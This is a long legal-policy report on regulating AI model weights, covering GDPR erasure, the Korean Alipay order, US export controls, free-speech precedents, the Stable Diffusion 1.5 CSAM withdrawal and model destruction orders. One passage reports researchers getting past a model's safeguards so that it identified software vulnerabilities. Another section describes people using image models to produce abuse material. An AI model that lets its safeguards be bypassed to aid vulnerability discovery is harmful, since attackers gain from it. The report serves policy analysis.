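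They can then look at tests of the finished model. The developer should record who attacked it, when and how, and what happened. Besides regurgitation, the attacks should include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct the data from the model's behaviour. The Board warns that passing such tests proves resistance only to the attacks tried. It also suggests recording the ratio of training data to weights, but the ratio is weak evidence of what a model has memorized about any one person, just as it is for any one novel.

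If the documents do not convince a regulator that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This puts a complainant like Mia Müller in a much better position than a copyright owner, because she can complain without first extracting anything from the model. GEMA had to get its members' songs out of ChatGPT before it could win its case.

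### Using a model after unlawful training

The Board then considers a developer who had no legal basis for training on the personal data. The consequences depend on what personal data remains in the weights and who uses them.

| The trained model | Who uses it | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds personal data | The developer | May make later use unlawful, depending on the case |
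| Still holds personal data | Another company | Depends partly on whether that company checked how the developer trained the model |
| Is anonymous | Either | None on running the model |

If the developer keeps using the model itself, an order to delete the unlawfully processed data also prevents it from using that data later. If the developer relies on a legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts against it when a regulator weighs that interest against people's rights.

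The Lyon hospital is in the position of the other company. The Board expects it to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, in more detail if the model poses greater risks to the people in the data. If a court had publicly condemned the training, the hospital could not claim that it didn't know. The Board's position is clearly different from the Hamburg paper's. It resembles the British import rule, which also depends on what a business knew or should have known, but the Board's approach requires the business to make its own inquiries.

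If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, although it does apply to any personal data that users type in. The cat-and-dog classifier would probably count as anonymous, so the firm that trained it on customers' photographs could generally keep using it, whereas the FTC's usual wording would require the firm to delete it.

Even if a model is anonymous, the Board says that regulators can still take corrective measures over the original training, and it lists erasing the model among them. Erasing a harmless classifier would be hard to justify as proportionate, but the opinion does not rule it out.

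### When European regulators may order erasure

Article 58 of the GDPR gives regulators their corrective powers. The EDPB says a regulator could take steps such as imposing a fine, temporarily limiting processing, or ordering the developer to erase the part of the data set that it processed unlawfully. Where partial erasure is not possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole data set, the model, or both. A regulator can act without a complaint.

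The order must be proportionate. A regulator may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could correct the breach by retraining. For Ana, whose picture was one of two billion in the training set of a large general model, these factors favour retraining without her picture, or some form of unlearning, over destroying a billion-dollar model. If the model could reproduce her face on request, her case for erasure would be much stronger.

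National law can add to these powers. The Board mentions an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law. The rule would seem to forbid using model weights that still contain such data, but it probably would not apply to an anonymous model.

No European regulator appears to have used its power to make a company erase a large language model. The clearest order so far to destroy a model under a data protection law comes from South Korea.

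### The Korean order against Alipay

Apple wanted to know whether App Store customers would have enough money in their accounts to cover their purchases. The payment company Alipay used data from the Korean payment service Kakao Pay to build a model that gave each customer a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, PIPC (2025), found that Kakao Pay had supplied the data without its users' consent.

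Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about some 16 million users, in three batches, so that Alipay could build the model. The data included account balances, recent payments, and phone numbers and email addresses that had been hashed (converted into codes). From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, on about 40 million people in total, and Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model.

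In January 2025 the Commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million), and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. It said destroying the model addressed "the root cause" of the violations, because Alipay had built it on data that Kakao Pay had unlawfully provided and sent abroad. Like the FTC, the Commission based its order on the model's origin. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes the order as the point at which model deletion became real in Korea, after a 2021 case against Scatter Lab had confirmed that the country's privacy law covers AI training data.

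In Europe, Alipay could have argued that a model for predicting empty accounts is anonymous because it retains no information about any particular person. Alipay would still have needed a legal basis for processing customers' data to score them. The order is also a limited guide to what a regulator would do with a chatbot. Alipay's model had a single purpose, and the unlawful data was central to it, so the order destroyed little that Alipay had built lawfully.

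Kakao Pay challenged its own penalties, and the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against it on 11 June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court held that users had agreed to the use of their data for identity checks and billing, but not for transfer to Alipay or for NSF scores. Kakao Pay had also sent data about people who did not use Apple's services. The company was considering an appeal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. The judgment supports the finding that the data was transferred unlawfully, but the court reviewed the sanctions on Kakao Pay, not the order to destroy Alipay's model.

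### The proposal to change the definition of personal data

The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether weights can be personal data. Its closest recent ruling, from September 2025, concerned pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the ruling confirmed that such data can be personal in certain circumstances.

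The European Commission cited that case when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, on 19 November 2025. It wanted to add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the new text, whether information counted as personal data would have depended more on who held it, so the same file could be personal data for one company but not for another.

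For weights, the change might have helped a cloud company that stored a customer's encrypted model and could not run it. It would have helped the Lyon hospital less, because the hospital can type a name into the model and read the answer.

The member states resisted the new test, and a compromise text of 21 May removed it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They would keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymization, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had also opposed the Commission's version. Wiewiórowski said it would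 "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

Another part of the package would allow some use of sensitive data, such as health information, in developing and operating AI. In a negotiating paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting this to processing that is "incidental and residual". A developer could then have a defence if traces of someone's medical history remained in a model despite the developer's precautions. That would make it easier to keep such a model, but it would not settle whether the weights are personal data.

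None of this was law by late October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 22 October) explained that negotiations between the EU institutions could not start until it had.

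## Export controls on weights and earlier bans on code

In January 2025 the US government put the weights of the most advanced closed AI models on its export control list. It was concerned that a foreign military or terrorist group could use a strong enough model to develop weapons or attack computer networks.

### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added entry 4E091 to its control list in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. The Bureau used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

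The rule gives a worked example of the count for a very simple network. With N weights and D training examples, training takes

C = 6 × N × D

operations, because each example needs 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to correct the weights. Researchers use the same formula as a rough estimate for language models, with D as the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, with its 15 trillion training tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, a sixteenth of the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach it.

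A company might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, so the rule sometimes counted the large model's computation too. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to count the computation used to generate it. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the computation used to train that model.

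The Bureau exempted published weights because it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger model.

The treatment of everything else depended mostly on who received the weights:

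| Recipient | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Company based in the US or one of 18 partners, such as Japan or Germany | No licence needed if it met security conditions, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |
| Company based and located anywhere else, such as Brazil or China | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Anyone downloading published weights | No control |
| Anyone using a hosted model | No new restriction |

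An American developer could thus have posted a model for anyone to download, but could not have sent the same file privately to one customer in São Paulo. The distinction makes more sense for hosted models, because a user who only sends prompts can lose access at any time, while someone who has the file can strip out its safeguards and keep using it permanently. The Bureau also thought that further copies would be difficult to stop after a single leak.

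### Rescission, and the order on Fable 5

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department also promised a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

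According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also restricts chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a model on American chips, but does not appear to replace the licence requirement for finished weights.

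In between, the government had briefly controlled two models by letter. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, but trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

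Lawfare described the order as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. Fable 5's users had hosted access but never received the weights, so the order did nearly the reverse of the Diffusion Rule, which had restricted weights but not hosted access.

That makes the order's legal basis doubtful. Under the export regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights would probably qualify, but calls it a considerable stretch to include answering a prompt. The government could respond that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training on the answers. But the regulations weaken that argument, because they don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States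 object code, the machine-readable version of a program, as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Bans on Chinese models

In addition to the controls on exporting American weights, some members of Congress have tried to ban imports of Chinese ones. In January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill did not mention downloads, but if an English court can treat a download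 of Stable Diffusion as an import, an American prosecutor could argue the same about R1.

Hawley's bill would have applied to technology based on where it was developed, so it would have covered a weak Chinese translation model but not a far more dangerous American model. The bill appears never to have left committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Proposals limited to the government's own computers have done better. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep federal agencies from using models made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It does not appear to have passed as a separate law, but the defence authorization act of December 2025 required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Several states, including Texas and New York, have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. These measures raise few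 free-speech problems because an employer can choose its own software. They also do not make the model files contraband for anyone else.

A ban on private use would have to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts have not decided whether weights count as speech, but they have dealt with three other kinds of file that the authorities wanted to suppress.

### Encryption code

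In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export it, and posting it on the internet counted as exporting. He sued in 1995.

The trial judge in *Bernstein v. United States* compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to German or French. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, 2–1, that Snuffle's source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another much as mathematicians use equations. The court therefore treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule under which people need official permission before they speak. It held the requirement unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants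 had no guarantee of a prompt decision or a hearing in court.

Bernstein's victory is weaker than its reputation suggests. The judges ruled only on source code and left the question of object code undecided. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000 and the larger panel never ruled.

The ban had failed in practice long before that. PGP, a far better-known encryption program, had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Its developers later printed the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the working program. Doing this with a large model would be impractical, and people could not understand the weights by reading them. At a thousand numbers per page, Llama 3.1 70B would fill 70 million pages.

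The export regulations still contain the government's answer to Bernstein. In a note it reprinted in the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The Bureau could use the same argument to defend a control on weights.

### A program for copying DVDs

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only approved players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and others wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids importing, offering or otherwise trafficking in technology designed primarily to get around such protection. Like the British law on image-generators, this ban depends on the technology's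 purpose, but it does not cover mere possession.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program can be speech even though it also makes a computer do something. But it held that the law targeted what DeCSS did, not any idea the code expressed. Such a restriction has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, meaning that it must serve a substantial government interest and burden no more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

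By then hundreds of other sites had copied the program, and supporters had printed it on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. Software for decrypting DVDs remains easy to find. The order bound only Corley, a prominent distributor, and people acting with him, so the studios could not use it to remove copies posted by others.

### Gun files

In May 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, published files for 3D-printing a pistol. The State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of technical data about weapons. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

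Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The trial judge assumed the files were speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2016 without deciding the free-speech question. It reasoned that if the company published and then lost, nobody could take the files back, so the public interest favoured waiting. One judge dissented, calling the licence requirement a prior restraint much like the one in Bernstein. The majority's reasoning would help the government in a case over open weights, where publication is just as irreversible.

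The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved most gun files to the Commerce Department's list. Published material is normally outside that list, but the new rule made an exception for files posted online and ready to load into a machine that makes a gun or its frame. An appeals court held in 2021 that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the transfer on the grounds the states had raised. Weights are also ready to load into a machine, and the exception for gun files shows that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights was a policy choice that a later administration could try to reverse.

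### Whether weights are speech

A government lawyer would first point out that nobody can read weights. A colleague could learn Bernstein's idea by reading Snuffle, but an engineer looking at a Llama file could not say which numbers make the model good at French. Nobody wrote the weights either, because a training program set them. Object code is a closer comparison than source code, but it is translated from something a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original.

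The fact that people can't read weights doesn't by itself settle whether they count as speech. People can't read the grooves of a vinyl record either, but banning a record for its lyrics would plainly restrict speech. A model's defenders could say that running it similarly recovers language from the file, and that the developer shaped that language by choosing the training texts and rewarding some answers over others. The comparison is incomplete, because a record holds one performance that somebody meant to publish, while a developer has never seen most of what a general-purpose model will write.

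Memorized books complicate both arguments. If Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, its weights contain speech in the ordinary sense. A developer who has told a copyright judge that weights are just statistics would find it awkward to make this point in a free-speech case. The point might not help much anyway, since the government would want to control the model for its abilities even if it had memorized nothing.

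The better argument against an import ban is based on users' interest in receiving information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who downloads a Chinese model to question it about Chinese history has a similar interest. Congress has recognized this interest in the sanctions law, which bars the president from restricting "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its output arguably qualify. A new statute could override that exemption but not the First Amendment.

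The government's best recent precedent is the Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025. The Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, mainly because China could use the app to collect data on Americans. That reason would support a ban on DeepSeek's hosted chatbot, but it is much weaker for the model's weights, because a user can run them on a computer with no internet connection.

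If courts follow *Corley*, they will probably give weights some protection but apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on them. A licence requirement for sending closed weights privately to a foreign company would then have a good chance of being upheld, since it hardly affects public debate. A licence requirement for publishing weights would be more likely to be struck down, especially if officials could refuse without giving reasons or meeting a deadline. Hawley's import ban looks weakest, because it would have covered harmless models along with dangerous ones.

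Intermediate scrutiny also requires a restriction to do some good, and banning a file does less good if anyone can still get it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order on Fable 5 and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. An American export control is most likely to work while only the developer has the file.

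## Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawing a model that anyone could download

The New York company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing power to train it. The model belongs to the family of image generators that Getty sued over in London. In August 2024, after months of criticism over child sexual abuse images in the model's training data, Runway removed it from the main site where people downloaded it. It was still the most popular image generator on that site and had been downloaded millions of times.

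### Illegal images behind the links

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a caption with a link to a picture on the public web. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that compiled it, stressed that the collection contains no images. Anyone training a model on it must download the pictures from the links.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. He combined four methods. Cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file, find exact copies of known illegal images. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, calculates a fingerprint that can still match after someone resizes a picture. A similarity search and automatic classifiers then found further candidates.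 According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images. They sent the links to child protection organizations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed matches where it could.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties validated 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers had examined just over 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the collection, and thought that 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount". Multiplying 1,008 by 200 would give a reasonable estimate for the whole collection only if the examined entries were typical of the rest.

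LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024, after checking the original against about 16 million hashes from child protection groups and removing 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links that led to known abuse images, because many of the links were probably dead by then. That bound is reasonable for someone downloading the pictures in 2024, but a developer who downloaded them in 2022 could have received images that have since disappeared. Hash lists also leave out any abuse images that nobody has identified.

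Publishing a list of the 2,236 links would have given people a directory of abuse images. LAION avoided this by removing about 65 million entries at once, nearly all of them harmless. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever the new version lacks, without learning which entries were illegal. A model can't be cleaned in a comparable way, because its weights have no separate entry for each picture.

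### Training on illegal images, memorizing them and generating new ones

Accounts of the case often conflate three claims for which the evidence is quite different: that the training links led to illegal images, that the weights memorized such images, and that the model can generate new ones.

Some of the training links are known to have led to illegal images, and Stable Diffusion very likely trained on some of those images. Of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's hashes, 788 were in the English-language part of the collection. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a stage of Stable Diffusion's training that ran for 237,000 steps on that part. It is not known which links still worked when the developers downloaded the pictures.

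Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded all the pictures, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images. A folder of those pictures would contain contraband per se. The weights are a separate file and would contain any of the images only if the model had memorized them.

No published evidence shows that Stable Diffusion 1.5 memorized an abuse image, though it could have. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes researchers extracting training pictures by using the original captions, or without the captions by first fine-tuning the model. Duplicates make memorization more likely, and Thiel found repeated abuse images in the collection and worried that the repetition would reinforce images of particular victims. Researchers can't safely run the usual extraction experiments without legal authorization, because a successful one would produce an illegal image. The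 lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that the model memorized nothing illegal.

There is much more evidence that people use models of this kind to generate new abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, written with the child safety group Thorn, described the practice six months before Thiel examined LAION-5B. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation studied more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal. Such counts don't show which model produced an image or whether someone had adapted the model first.

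A model may be able to create child sexual abuse material by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, as *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out. The *IEEE Spectrum* article is therefore too simple when it explains this ability by saying that models have seen examples of the material, though that may also contribute. Thiel thought the illegal images probably had some influence on the output, but not necessarily a drastic one.

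Retraining Stable Diffusion without the 2,236 links would therefore remove the known illegal images from its training data and any memorized copies from the model. The new model might still be able to generate abuse images. Reducing that ability would require removing much more, such as lawful pornography. The stricter of LAION's two cleaned versions drops about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, to exclude most explicit pictures.

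### The removal in August 2024

Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. He was mainly concerned with what the models could produce, since later versions of Stable Diffusion also used LAION data but were harder to misuse.

The model stayed online for another eight months. In the final month it was downloaded from its main page more than six million times, according to *IEEE Spectrum*, although many of these downloads were probably programs fetching the same file again. Runway took the model down on 29 August 2024, shortly after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available. LAION released its cleaned data the next day.

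Nobody publicly accepted responsibility for what people had done with the model. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The host said it had not taken the model down itself, and Stability AI said it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. No court or regulator appears to have ordered the removal.

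Another site kept a copy, along with hundreds of models derived from it. A spokesperson for the site told *IEEE Spectrum* that its operators didn't know what data Runway had used, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

Nobody has counted the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on private computers. The best recent figures cover LoRA add-ons, which adapt an existing model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) surveyed 63,288 of them on one large platform. About 4%, or some 2,500 files, were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, nearly two years after Runway withdrew it. Most are presumably harmless. Because an add-on works only with its base model, anyone who uses one of these files must have access to a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a close descendant. Almost 69% of the add-ons were for FLUX, a newer family of models, which suggests that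 better alternatives have reduced the old model's use more than its removal did.

### What can still be done after publication

A host, a developer, a licence and a court can each limit the spread of a published model in a different way:

| | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Delete its own copy and screen uploads | Has no control over other sites or past downloads |
| Developer | Stop publishing, ask others to delete, release a safer model | Cannot switch off copies on other people's computers |
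| Licence | Forbid certain uses and give grounds for a lawsuit | Does not physically prevent any use |
| Court | Order named people or companies to stop distributing or to delete | Can act only against people it can identify |

A host can easily block exact copies of a model by their hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Descriptions don't help much either, because the uploader writes them. Only 21% of the add-ons that Africa and colleagues surveyed came with detailed training records.

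They therefore tested whether a host could tell what an add-on was for from its weights alone. An add-on changes a table of weights in the base model by an amount ΔW. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

so an input x changes the model's internal state by γ(aᵀx)w. The vector a determines which inputs activate the add-on, w is the direction of the change it then makes, and γ is the strength. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w without running the model. An uploader who renamed the trigger word or changed the add-on's strength would leave that direction intact.

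The researchers trained harmless add-ons, rather than using illegal ones, on faces of children, young people and adults, then tested whether a classifier could tell the three groups apart. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is promising because the test does not generate any images. However, a detector of children's faces is only a stand-in for a detector of abuse models, and each base model needs its own detector. Even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 630 add-ons in a collection the size of the one they surveyed. The method also does not help with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which nobody adapted for abuse.

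The developer has even less control than a host over what people do with their copies. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a home computer without an internet connection, so Runway cannot disable it. By contrast, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could shut it off for every user because none of them had the weights.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence prohibits using the model to exploit or harm minors. Its closest equivalent to a recall clause is a request that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. These terms may influence a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, but they are unlikely to stop someone already prepared to commit a serious crime. A new licence would not withdraw the copyright permissions for old copies, because the original licence granted them irrevocably.

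A court can do more, because it can fine or imprison people who disobey. It could order Runway and the major hosts to stop distributing the model, as an American court ordered Eric Corley to stop posting DeCSS, and it could order a company to delete its internal copies. To delete a private copy, the authorities first have to find out who has it and then get legal power to search the computer.

A possession offence can give people a reason to delete copies that the authorities don't know about. But Britain's new offence depends on a model's purpose, so it does not cover an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

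Removing the main download page still has some effect, because many people use whatever model is easiest to get, and software that automatically fetches the file from the old address stops working. But the removal mostly inconveniences casual users. People determined to misuse the model have the strongest reason to keep a copy.

### Recall under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between taking a product back and stopping its supply. European Commission's *Article 3* gives these definitions:

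- Recall is any measure meant to get an AI system back from deployers who already have it, take it out of service or disable it.
- Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

By these definitions, Runway's removal of its download page resembles a withdrawal, and there was no recall. Both terms are defined by what a measure aims to do, so a measure can count as a recall even if most copies stay in use. The term "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so the definition of recall covers a copy at a design studio but not one on a hobbyist's laptop.

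These definitions cover AI systems, which are complete products such as apps. For general-purpose models, *Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Act does not define recall for models, so the Commission would presumably adapt the definition for systems.

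The power has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to withdraw or recall a model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's first formal step was to send providers requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely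 but no longer unthinkable.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be a poor candidate for Article 93. A general-purpose model must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and an old image generator probably does not qualify. Runway has already stopped publishing it. If the Commission requested a recall, Runway could ask users to delete their copies, but it probably has no list of those users.

A newer rule is more relevant to products built on the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which applied from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban covers suppliers of systems intended for this purpose. It also covers suppliers of other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and they have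 not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A company that launched an image service based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without effective filters would therefore face considerable legal risk, even if it intended the service for other uses.

The rule does not make existing copies contraband. A business may keep using a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures, and breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make prohibited ones. According to the regulation's preamble, the steps a supplier can reasonably take to correct misuse depend on how it released the system, for example as open source. The supplier of a hosted service can add a filter for every user at once. If a developer has published the weights and adds a filter to the next version, people can still use the old one.

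## Carrying out a destruction order: copies, descendants, retraining and proof

Runway could not recall Stable Diffusion 1.5 because too many other people had the file. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can more easily obey an order to destroy a model. But it will probably have more copies than it realizes, and customers and suppliers may hold some of them.

Suppose a US court finds that a company trained a 70-billion-weight language model partly on pirated novels, and orders the company to destroy the model, every copy and anything derived from it. The company runs a chatbot on the model, has supplied the weights to a few business customers, and once published an early version for researchers.

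### What the company has to find

The company stores each weight in two bytes, so the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Each server that runs the chatbot usually keeps its own copy, so 200 servers would hold 28 terabytes of copies.

The files left over from training are larger. Developers save checkpoints during a long run so a hardware failure doesn't force them to start again. In a common setup, a full checkpoint uses 14 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that help the training program decide how far to adjust the weight next. For this model, one checkpoint takes up about 980 gigabytes, and a hundred take up 98 terabytes. Anyone who has a checkpoint can discard the extra numbers and run the model.

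| Item | Where it is likely to be | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Company servers, business customers | 140 GB |
| Published early version | Download sites, researchers' computers | 140 GB |
| Full training checkpoints | Training cluster, archives | 980 GB each |
| Compressed versions | Servers, laptops, customers | About 70 GB at one byte per weight |
| Backups | Cloud providers, offline storage | Same as the original |
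| Fine-tuned versions | Company teams, customers | 140 GB, or much less for an add-on |
| Distilled models (trained on the model's answers) | Whoever trained them | Any size |
| Text the model generated | Customers' documents, later training sets | Any size |

Compressed versions are easy to overlook because someone else may have made them. NVIDIA, for example, made *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* from Meta's chat model by cutting most of the weights from 16 bits to 8, which roughly halved the file size.

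Cloud providers may keep backups in several data centres. The company can delete the copies that its account controls, but may have to rely on the provider's assurance that the rest have been deleted. If it encrypted the backups, it can destroy the key instead, which makes them all unreadable without anyone having to find them.

The company's power over customers' copies depends on its contracts. If its licence requires customers to delete the weights on request, it can enforce that term. OkCupid had no such term to enforce when Clarifai had its users' photographs. The company can only ask the researchers who downloaded the early version to delete it.

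### How far to follow the descendants

The case for applying the order to a model's descendants is strongest when they still contain the original weights in some form. A compressed file holds less precise versions of the same numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The chat version of Llama 3.1 still held memorized books after Meta had trained it not to reproduce them. A LoRA add-on stops being useful once its owner deletes the original model.

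Distillation produces a new model with its own weights. Meta expressly allows people to use Llama 3.1's output to train other models, so a popular model can have many distilled descendants unknown to its developer. Whether a descendant contains a memorized novel depends on the text the original model generated to train it. A small model trained on 100,000 customer-service replies could not learn a novel from them, though its owner would still have benefited from the original model.

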